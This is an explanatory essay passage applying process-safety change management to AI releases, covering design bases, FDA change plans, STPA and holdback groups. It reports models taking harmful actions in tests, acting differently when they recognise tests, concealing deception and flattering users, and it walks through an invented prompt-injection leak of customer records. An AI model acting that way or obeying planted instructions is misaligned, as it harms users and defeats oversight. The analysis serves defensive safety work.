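Anthropic's later tests show that a short record can mislead. Anthropic recreated part of its incidents in a simulation and measured how often each model took a severely harmful action. The rates for its larger models, in the order Anthropic lists them, were 21%, 22%, 39%, 82%, 31% and 33%. Someone who saw only the first four could reasonably have concluded that there was drift, but the next two were much lower. Anthropic cautions that the test may not rank the models precisely and that the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce.

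Barkett and colleagues propose to code successive versions of companies' safety policies as stricter or looser, then compare the changes with safety incidents and competitors' actions. This would be a useful test, but it needs more revisions than one company is likely to have made so far. Even if each revision were equally likely to loosen or tighten a policy, at least five out of six would loosen it about 11% of the time. Competitors also release models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a release. Internal records of why a company made each change would be better evidence than the dates alone.

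## Do AI products have a design basis?

To tell whether an AI company's releases are drifting, someone has to know what to compare them with. Engineers compare a process plant with its design basis, which states a limit, such as the 12,500 kg an hour that the relief valve in the earlier example could discharge. They can then measure how close the plant is to that limit, in that case by calculating the flow through the fully open control valve. The design basis also serves as a baseline because it stays the same when somebody makes a change. A company can revise it, but only by deciding to do so and justifying the new figure.

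An AI product needs a limit, a way to measure the product against it, and a fixed baseline before anyone can judge the sum of its changes. Without a limit, a reviewer can measure a change but cannot say whether it is too large. Without a way to measure against the limit, reviewers cannot tell when the product is getting close to it. If the baseline moves with each release, they cannot see how much the product has changed in total.

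### Documents that AI companies already publish

Four kinds of document might serve as a design basis:

| Document | Stated limit | Way to measure distance | Fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Usually none for later versions | Compare current settings with the tested ones | Usually a new card for each major model |
| Behaviour specification | A few absolute rules, but mostly principles | Tests of how often the model complies | Revised often, though old editions survive |
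| Capability threshold | Yes, for severe harms | Tests, which can be inconclusive | Outlasts single releases, but the company can rewrite it |
| Safety case | Yes, if it says what counts as safe enough | The evidence in the case | Only if later cases keep the same criteria |

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model, describing how the model was tested and the results. The test conditions, such as the system prompt, tools and safeguards, resemble the conditions for which engineers design a plant. They can greatly affect the results, as OpenAI found when it added its production prompt and software to a test like the one behind the Hugging Face incident. The results may therefore mean little after a company changes the prompt or adds a tool.

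OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with part of this problem. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. This should keep the reports accurate, but a reader would still need the original report to see the total change.

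Behaviour specifications describe how a model should act. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Anthropic's equivalent, the constitution for Claude, relies mainly on the model's judgement, with a few absolute prohibitions. Those prohibitions are limits, but most of the guidance in both documents is hard to quantify.

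The GPT-4o update shows why measurement matters. By April 2025 the Model Spec already included an instruction not to be sycophantic, but OpenAI's launch tests did not cover it. OpenAI had begun to test compliance with the Model Spec more generally, and had announced early results that February in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). The text also changes, and a copy in Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec* includes the statement that the specification "will be continuously updated". OpenAI could still get a fixed baseline by testing each new model against an old edition as well as the current one.

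A model can also do harm while following its specification. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that AI developers often confuse safety with a system doing what they intended. Safety engineers examine the intended behaviour for hazards too. The Flixborough bypass carried cyclohexane between reactors as its builders intended for two months before it ruptured.

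Capability thresholds come closest to a plant's operating limits. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and for a model that reaches Critical it also requires safeguards during development. But a model that crosses a threshold is not prohibited; it needs stronger safeguards. The thresholds also concern severe harms, so a slow rise in flattery would not cross one.

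It can also be hard to tell which side of a threshold a model is on. In August 2026, OpenAI had determined only that its Astra models "may have a critical level of cyber capability". It still applied the strictest security requirements, which is the cautious response to that uncertainty.

The thresholds don't move with each release, but companies write them and can change them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that developers may update these policies as they learn more about the risks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its framework. A rewrite may make the rules stricter, but the framework also lets OpenAI respond to competitors. AiNews quotes a clause that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk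 system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed. A refinery cannot raise a vessel's design pressure on the grounds that a competitor runs its own vessels harder.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". A good one could meet all three conditions, because its writers have to state what is acceptable, in what context and on what evidence. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold to gather "more evidence of alignment" (quoted in Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). That phrase doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough, as a safety case would have to.

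OpenAI proposed using safety cases for frontier training the following month. A safety case for a training run would not automatically cover the finished product, which may have different tools, users and safeguards. If the company writes a new case for every model and adjusts the criteria each time, the baseline moves just as it does without a safety case.

### Change control plans for medical devices

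The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to deal with this problem because makers of medical software want to retrain it after approval. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) report in *AEGIS* that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning by June 2026. The FDA traditionally approved a "locked" algorithm and reviewed each significant update separately. Since Congress changed the law in 2022, a company can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the planned changes without asking again.

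FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which FDA reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- A description of modifications, listing a limited number of specific changes and the performance the company expects after each one.
- A modification protocol, explaining how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it. The company sets the pass marks in advance and does not release a change that fails.
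- An impact assessment, covering the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another and their cumulative impact.

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. Under the plan, the maker may do so if the retrained monitor's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, stays within a stated margin of the original device's. This condition specifies what to measure, a fixed baseline to compare it with, and a limit on the difference.

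In the same example, the maker finds that the retrained software can also predict an emergency before it begins. The plan did not include prediction, so the maker needs a new authorisation before it can offer that function. A change of user can also require a new authorisation. For example, an existing plan for software that helps doctors assess skin lesions does not cover a version that patients use directly.

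FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified version. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, explain the danger of testing against only the latest version. They borrow the term "bio-creep" from drug trials, where it means a gradual decline over a series of approvals. In their framework, an update is acceptable if it improves at least one measure and worsens the others by no more than a small margin.

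One device they discuss looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. It detected 87% of blockages and correctly cleared 89% of scans with no blockage. Suppose the margin is 2 points, and the maker alternates between two kinds of update. One lowers the detection rate by 2 points and raises the correct clearance rate by 0.5, and the other does the reverse. Every update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but after ten updates the detection rate has fallen to 79.5% and the clearance rate to 81.5%. Comparing each update with the original device would stop the second one, because it leaves the device 1.5 points worse on both measures.

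Comparing each update only with the original causes a different problem. If detection later improves to 95%, the maker could lose the whole gain and still pass. Testing errors also accumulate. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad update, a maker that submits 20 bad updates has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

In Feng and colleagues' simulations, performance often declined under simple approval rules that did not control these errors. Rules that did control them limited the decline without greatly reducing approval of good updates. But the simulations assumed that the patients stayed the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that this kind of protection can fail if the data change over time.

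A recent update to Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans to help diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows how a real plan works. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Fibresolve's maker, tested the second version on the same 300 patients as the authorised first version. The new version correctly identified 44.6% of patients with the disease (sensitivity), up from 41.0%, and correctly cleared 88.0% of those without it (specificity), up from 86.6%. Both differences could be due to chance, but the plan required only that the new version be less than 10 percentage points worse.

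That margin is wide for a device whose sensitivity starts at 41%. If each version lost 9 points from the one before, sensitivity would fall to 14% after three updates. The plan prevents this by also requiring every version to exceed 30% sensitivity and 80% specificity, so the second update would fail at 23% sensitivity.

FDA's approach has weaknesses as a model for cumulative change. The guidance is not binding and lets companies propose their own margins. For devices authorised by comparison with an existing product, a later version must be compared with the device as it was before any changes under the plan. But once FDA clears a version that includes those changes, that version can become the new comparator. The baseline therefore moves, though less often than every release and only after an outside review. FDA does not intend to re-examine whether the earlier changes were adequate.

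Afdideh and colleagues used sepsis-prediction software to test a system for keeping a fixed reference. The original version had a sensitivity of 72.3%, and the minimum was 66%. After they deliberately contaminated the training data, a new version scored 70.2%. This was above the minimum, but the system sent the version for clinical review because it was more than 1.5 points below the original. The next version scored even lower, at 69.7%, but the system approved it. A company would have to check that such a rule works consistently before relying on it. Afdideh and colleagues also note that FDA's database of adverse events cannot show gradual decline, because a slow loss of accuracy is not a reportable event.

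The EU's AI Act has a similar idea for high-risk systems. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, except for changes that the provider defined and documented in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how precisely the provider must define these changes. A vague definition could therefore exempt almost any update from a new assessment.

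### Operational design domains

Developers of automated vehicles limit each vehicle to an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which they intend it to drive itself, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. If it starts to snow and snow is outside the domain, the vehicle has to stop safely or hand over to a person.

An ODD describes where the vehicle may operate, so engineers need a separate standard for how safely it must behave there. In Khlaaf's example, the vehicle must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or turn at more than 2 metres per second squared. Engineers can measure that on a test track and apply the same limit to every software version.

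Small extensions to a self-driving car's operational design domain can still combine into conditions that nobody has tested. A company might start with dry streets in daylight, then add night driving, rain and a new district. If it tests each addition separately, it may never test a rainy night in the new district. Three additions give eight combinations, and ten give 1,024. The company therefore has to list the combinations it has tested as well as the individual conditions.

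*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the concept to AI agents. Its ODD covers what an agent is permitted to do as well as what it is able to do. For example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy may bar it at certain hours. If an agent operates outside the domain, the safety guarantees that depend on that domain no longer hold. By the same reasoning, a company that gives its AI office assistant access to payroll records could no longer rely on tests run without that access.

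### Can a general-purpose model have limits?

A chemical plant makes a few products from known materials, whereas people use a chatbot for almost anything. Khlaaf argued in 2023 that without a defined operating envelope, general models had so many applications that assessing their safety was intractable. A developer cannot list every use, let alone set a limit for each one.

People also discover abilities after release. A user may find a new way to prompt a model, or a business may connect it to a tool the developer never tested. Approved medical devices can also turn out to have functions their makers didn't expect, as in FDA's monitor example, but the maker needs permission before offering the new function. A chatbot's users can start using an unexpected ability the day they discover it.

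Another difficulty is that a test can no longer show which model is safer once models pass every task in it. A model that passes all 200 tasks could still fail as often as 1.5% of the time, so a version that fails 1% of the time might look the same as one that fails 0.1% of the time. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, or mistake a real system for part of a test, as in Anthropic's 2026 incidents.

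These are good reasons to doubt that a model can have one design basis for all its uses, but they are less persuasive for a particular product. A pump manufacturer can state a pump's maximum pressure without knowing which plant will use it, but the plant's owner has to work out whether the relief valve is large enough. Similarly, a developer can test a model in general, while the company that puts it into a product can list that product's users, tools and permissions.

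A product built for a narrow purpose can still have broad abilities. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents from domain-specific ones, and classifies Claude Code as general-purpose because it can edit files, run commands and use the internet. People can give a coding assistant many tasks unrelated to programming, so its limits have to come from what it can access.

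*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes setting such limits for agents that manage computer networks through an "operational assurance contract", which links each level of autonomy to permitted tools, required evidence, independent checks, execution limits and duties to reverse a change. The paper also finds that evidence is fairly strong for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete for agents that change a network's configuration. Companies can therefore more easily support a design basis for the first kind of agent, which can do less damage.

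Limits on tools and permissions also do little about harm from the conversation itself. The sycophantic GPT-4o could encourage an impulsive decision without using any tools. For a general chatbot, a company would have to choose particular harms, measure them and set a maximum for each, and it would inevitably miss some. This partial design basis would still be more useful for finding drift than a comparison with last month's release.

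### A design basis for a coding assistant

Suppose a company gives its programmers an assistant that can write code and test it. The company could state the design basis in five lines:

| Subject | Limit | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Users and projects | 300 employees, working on 40 listed projects that contain no customer data | Access logs show no use outside the list |
| Tools and permissions | Edits files and runs tests in an isolated environment, with no access to live systems | Software compares actual permissions with the list every night |
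| Unattended work | No more than 30 minutes or 100 commands before a person looks | Session logs |
| Harmful actions | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 test tasks lead to an attempt to delete data, reveal a password or evade a restriction | The company runs 3,000 tasks that provide an opportunity |
| Human review | Reviewers reject at least 80% of seriously faulty code | The company plants known faults every month |

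These figures are invented. They would stay the same when the company installed a new model, rewrote the prompt or changed a default setting. To let the assistant work unattended for two hours, the company would have to change the third line openly.

The company can check the first three lines from logs and settings. The permissions need some care because tests are programs, so an assistant that can write and run them can run almost any code. The isolated environment therefore has to enforce the limit, and somebody has to check that the isolation works.

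A company can also measure human review by planting faults, provided that the reviewers don't know which faults it planted. The 80% figure may be optimistic, because people refused few dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial, although approving commands during a task differs from reviewing finished code.

The limit on harmful actions would be the hardest to check. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no harmful actions in 3,000 tasks would be only about 5%. Seeing none is therefore good evidence that the rate on those tasks is below the limit. But if the model recognises half of the tasks as tests and takes no harmful actions on those, only the other 1,500 provide any information, and the same result shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 500.

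Comparing one release with the next would be much harder than checking a release against the limit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.0 to 1.1 harmful actions per 1,000 tasks, the company would need to run about 1.6 million tasks on each version. Seven 10% rises in a row would nearly double the rate, and the company would probably miss every one of them with tests it could afford.

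The tasks also go out of date as the programmers' work changes, and they become a less reliable test if they end up in a model's training data. Replacing them would change the baseline unless the company also ran the original version on the new tasks. It can do that only while the original version is still available, and a company that rents its model from a developer may not control when the developer withdraws it.

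## Which process-safety checks would work for AI releases?

Once an AI product has a design basis, somebody still has to compare each release with it, and process plants have several ways to organise that work. An invented office assistant shows how each might transfer. In January the assistant can read the user's own email and files and write drafts. It stops after five minutes, and it asks the user before it sends, changes or deletes anything. Over the year, the company that sells it makes five releases, and reviewers approve each one:

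| Month | Release | Why the reviewers approved it |
|---|---|---|
| February | The assistant can work unattended for two hours | It still asks before it sends or changes anything |
| April | It can open web pages | It asks before opening each one |
| June | It approves routine actions automatically, including opening web pages | It can reach only the user's own files |
| September | It keeps notes from one session to the next | The notes stay in the user's account |
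| November | It can look up records in the employer's customer database | It cannot change them, and it still asks before sending email |

In October the assistant opens a supplier's web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction (prompt injection). The instruction is to look up customers whenever possible and put their details into the address of a page on the attacker's site. The assistant saves this as a note. In December a user gives the assistant a long task and leaves it unattended. The assistant finds the note, looks up customers and requests one page after another. Nobody has to approve the requests because opening a page is routine, and the attacker's server records every address. At one customer every two seconds, the assistant could leak 3,600 records in two hours, compared with 150 in the original five minutes.

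A well-trained model will often ignore such an instruction, but the company cannot count on it doing so every time.

### What counts as a change

For medical software, FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) counts any bug fix, patch or "tweak" as a design change, whatever the maker calls it. The maker must review and document every change, but has to notify FDA only of those that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

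The definition of a change has to cover more than code for an AI product. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) includes changes to prompt templates, tool descriptions, memory policies and the documents a system searches. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, adds new users, new tasks and new rules on what the system is authorized to do. All five releases would need a review under a definition this broad.

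Another approach is to define a change by its effect. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that government agencies using AI be required to give notice only of "material" changes, meaning those that significantly affect outcomes, reasoning or the people concerned. This avoids delaying trivial updates, but a developer cannot know a change's effect before testing it. The approach therefore works better for deciding how thorough a review should be than whether to hold one. Amazon's cloud guidance, *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements*, suggests something similar. A reworded prompt with no business impact passes quickly, while a new tool that affects legal compliance gets a full review. Even a reworded prompt needs some testing, though, because wording can affect a model's behavior. OpenAI, for example,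 reduced GPT-4o's flattery by changing the system prompt.

However a developer defines "change", users won't submit their own changes for review, such as adding rules that let Claude Code run some commands without asking. The developer could monitor such settings and start a review when, say, a quarter of users have switched off the same safeguard.

### Is a refreshed model a replacement in kind?

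A plant can skip the management-of-change review if a new part meets the design specification. An updated model with the same name should not qualify, because no specification describes a model's behaviour fully enough to show that new weights are equivalent to the old ones. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o, for example, kept the same name. The exemption could cover moving identical weights, prompts and settings to another server of the same type, and engineers can confirm with software that the files match exactly.

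A business that rents its model may not know when the model has changed. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns that providers do not always list what they change when they update hosted models, and that they retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release. It recommends treating a change of model as a full release. The business has to retest each step that uses the model, and one user's question may pass through several, such as checking that the question is safe, working out what the user wants and writing the answer.

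The business could also run the same few hundred tasks every night to detect unannounced changes. This would reveal a large shift in behaviour, but not a small rise in a rare kind of harm.

### The five questions, and one more

The American rule's five matters apply to software with little alteration. For the June release, the reviewers could ask:

| Matter | Question about automatic approval |
|---|---|
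| Technical basis | What shows that these actions are harmless? (If users approved nearly all of them, they may simply have stopped reading the requests.) |
| Impact on safety | Which earlier releases relied on the user's approval? |
| Operating procedures | What should customers' administrators now watch for, and how can they turn the feature off? |
| Time period | Is this permanent, or a trial with an end date? |
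| Authorization | Has somebody who is not responsible for sales or usage agreed to it? |

OSHA advises companies to consider whether even a subtle change, such as replacing a steel valve with a brass one, affects operating procedures. The AI company should tell administrators about automatic approval before it switches the feature on, just as a plant tells its operators about a change before making it.

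The question about earlier releases is the most likely to reveal the problem, though the American rule does not require it. The company could ask it routinely by keeping a register of safeguards and the releases that rely on them. In June, the entry for "user approval" would list web access, and the reviewers would see that they were about to remove the safeguard that had justified allowing it. They might then keep the approval step for unfamiliar websites. In November, the register would show that automatic approval depended on the assistant reaching only the user's own files.

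### Checks before launch

A staged release is the software equivalent of a pre-start-up review. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes one for guardrails, the software that screens for attacks on a language model. Engineers install the new version beside the old one and run both on a selected set of prompts. Specialists then examine the differences. Next, the new version runs in "shadow mode", processing real traffic without affecting customers. Finally, the company moves customers over gradually and keeps the old version ready in case of trouble. The process takes several days to several weeks.

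Barkett and colleagues argue that a release should advance to the next stage only when there is positive evidence that it is safe. Letting it advance unless somebody proves harm repeats NASA's reversal of the burden of proof. They also want whoever can stop a release to be independent of the people trying to ship it.

A check of the actual configuration might have prevented Anthropic's 2026 incidents, because trying to open a website from inside the test environment would have revealed the internet connection. The same check would not stop the office assistant's leak, because the leak does not require any part to malfunction. In November, a team would confirm that the database link could not change records and showed each user only what they were allowed to see, so the link would pass. Shadow mode is also less informative for an agent, because nobody can see what would have followed from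 actions it did not take.

### Permissions that expire

Software can end a permission automatically, whereas a clamp stays on a pipe until somebody removes it. If an employee needs the customer database for a two-week project and keeps the access for a year, the records are exposed for 26 times as long as necessary. An expiry date would prevent this and reduce the time during which permissions that are dangerous together overlap, but it would not reveal that the combination was dangerous.

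Expiry dates also fail if users click "renew" as readily as they click "approve". The company should limit the total time a permission can last, including renewals, as Hopkins's argument about failed safeguards implies, and require a new review after that. It also has to delete any notes the assistant made while using the database, or the information will remain available after the permission expires.

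### Re-examining the whole product

Five years between full reviews is too long for a product that changes this much in a single year. A full review would make more sense after a set number of releases, or whenever the assistant gains access to a new kind of data.

FDA takes a similar approach to medical devices. A maker files a 510(k) notification to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2016) reported that FDA, in draft guidance, asked makers to compare each changed device with the last cleared version and assess the cumulative effect of all changes since then. Innolitics, a consultancy for medical software makers, describes a "catch-up 510(k)", which a maker may need to file when changes that didn't each require a notification add up to a significantly different device.

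Comparing the December assistant with the January one would show that it could now reach customer records and open web pages without asking. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends keeping a safety case up to date by comparing each new configuration with the prior one. The company would also need to compare each one with the January version, so that the baseline stays fixed. It should not rely on January's checklist, though, because according to OSHA's guidelines, checklists work well for stable processes but may miss recent changes in one that has changed extensively.

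After listing the differences, the team also needs a method for working out how they could cause harm. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) proposes applying System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers already use in aviation and other industries. The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. It then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller receives. For every control action, the team asks whether harm could follow if the controller does not take the action, takes it, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops too soon. Finally, it works out how each of these cases could happen.

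For the office assistant, one control action is the user's approval:

- The approval is missing when the assistant opens a page automatically.
- The user gives it wrongly by clicking without reading.
- It comes too late if the assistant has already sent the request.
- It lasts too long if permission given in June still applies after the assistant gains access to the database in November.

The first and last of these would lead the team to the leak.

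A CCHAZID-style workshop would bring in people who know how customers really use the product, such as support staff and customers' administrators. They might report that users leave the assistant running overnight, or that support staff advise customers who complain about interruptions to widen automatic approval. Holroyd and colleagues describe how E.ON's participants record the worst event that each change that bypassed MOC could lead to, then assign someone to reduce the risk. But E.ON sets aside changes that went through MOC, a rule that would exclude all five releases, so an AI company would have to drop it. AWS recommends periodically reviewing whether an agent still suits the business process it serves, and these reviews could uncover some of the same changes.

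### What software makes easier and harder

Combinations of changes are much easier to test in an AI assistant than at a plant. Five features that can each be on or off give 32 versions of the assistant, and the company can test them all in isolated copies without endangering anyone. With many more features, it might have to test only pairs. That would reveal that web access and automatic approval can leak the user's own files, but it would miss the leak of customer records, which needs at least three features. The testers would also have to think of planting an instruction in one session and looking for its effect in another. Reviewers cannot work out what a model will do from a list of its features, whereas they can calculate the flow through a larger control valve.

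Logs can help investigators reconstruct what happened, and the company can restore an earlier version of the product within a day or so. But the company cannot recover leaked records, and notes the newer version wrote may remain after the rollback.

Frequent releases are a problem, perhaps more because of the delay than the labour. If six people spent half a day reviewing each of 250 releases a year, they would use 750 working days, or three to four full-time employees, which a large developer could afford. But reviewers who approve something every day may become less careful, as Anthropic's testers did after 50 permission requests. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* suggests stricter reviews for tools that can do a lot of damage and lighter ones for read-only assistants. This would save time, but the hidden instruction reached the office assistant through web access, which the company could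 easily have classed as read-only.

Attackers also change how risk has to be calculated. At a plant, an analyst can often treat process upsets as chance events that happen at a steady rate, but an attacker can choose how often to try. If a hidden instruction fools the assistant only once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker who tries 5,000 times has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

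An AI product also has no physical limit like a pipe's capacity, but a company can set limits in software. If the software let the assistant look up only 20 customers an hour, the two-hour leak would expose 40 records instead of 3,600. That limit would work even if nobody had foreseen how the leak would happen.

### Holdback groups

Some internet companies already measure the cumulative effect of their releases. They keep a small, randomly chosen group of users, called a long-term holdback group, on an old version for months while everyone else receives the updates. Five releases that each make something worse by 0.2 percentage points might all pass an ordinary A/B test, but a holdback group would show the combined difference of one point, along with any effects of the releases on one another.

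Suppose the office assistant has a million users, and the company keeps 50,000 of them on the January version. If 10% of the holdback group and 11% of the other users undo one of the assistant's actions in a month, the difference is far too large to be chance. The random error in the holdback group's figure is only about 0.13 percentage points.

A holdback group is less useful for detecting changes in rare accidents. Suppose the January version leaks data from one user in 100,000 each year, and the December version from five in 100,000. The company would expect about 48 leaks among the updated users and 0.5 in the holdback group. The holdback group would probably have no leaks, but that would also happen about 8% of the time if the releases had made no difference. Keeping half of all users on the old version would give a clearer answer, with about 5 leaks compared with 25, but those users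 would miss a year of improvements. The company would learn more by investigating each leak.

A holdback group also provides only a baseline, so the company still has to choose what to measure. A holdback group for GPT-4o would not have revealed a gradual rise in flattery unless OpenAI had measured flattery. The old version cannot stay completely unchanged, because its users need security fixes. People on the old version may also work with files that colleagues produced with the new one.

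### Proposals, trials and doubts

Several recent publications urge AI developers to learn from older industries. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that developers have applied few established principles of risk management, and calls for board oversight and independent auditors who can challenge decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* recommends techniques from fields like cybersecurity and finance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that new safety practices for the most advanced models often depart from established risk management and may undermine it. It also notes the lack of stable scientific consensus, which makes it harder to decide which older methods to adopt.

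In 2025, leading developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but described no systematic way to identify hazards. Mylius suggests that a developer assign one or two people to apply STPA to a single threat. They would compare the results with the hazards the developer already knew about, and record the cost.

The main evidence that this takes a manageable amount of work comes from Google, where two engineers spent five months on a part-time trial of STPA. If Google had known earlier about the defects they found, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But the trial was about the reliability of Google's services, not the safety of AI models, and hindsight can bias judgements about which past incidents a method would have prevented. One of the two people who wrote Google's account of the trial also co-wrote the STPA handbook. Mylius's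 own demonstration used a published sketch of an AI deployment, not a developer's real system.

Critics could object that STPA is slow, needs scarce expertise and depends on judgement instead of numbers. Mylius replies that a team can start with the worst losses, that someone who works in system safety can learn the method in a few weeks, and that there is little data to support numerical estimates anyway. These are good reasons for a trial, but they do not show that STPA would find more hazards than a developer's existing methods.

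No developer appears to have published a trial of MOC, CCHAZID or STPA on a series of AI releases. Anthropic came close when it froze its training environments and required repaired ones to pass review again, but these controls applied to training rather than to changes in a finished product.

A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer is more doubtful about how much can transfer. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), published by MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of highly advanced AI, points out that plant engineers usually have years of failure data and detailed models of cause and effect, while AI developers have benchmarks. The engineer concludes that traditional risk assessment mostly fails for the long-term effects of AI that is smarter than people, and favours an international ban on building it. This argument is weaker for the office assistant, because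 a company can list and test the assistant's permissions and data.

Engineers distinguish between evident and hidden failures. A driver soon notices a flat tyre but may not discover a flat spare until it is needed. Similarly, if developers train a model to pass tests for deception, it may learn to conceal deception, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends adding past failures to a product's tests and using them to retrain its defences. A company that uses the same examples for both may end up with an assistant that passes those tests but still falls for a slightly different attack, so it needs to keep some of its tests out of training.
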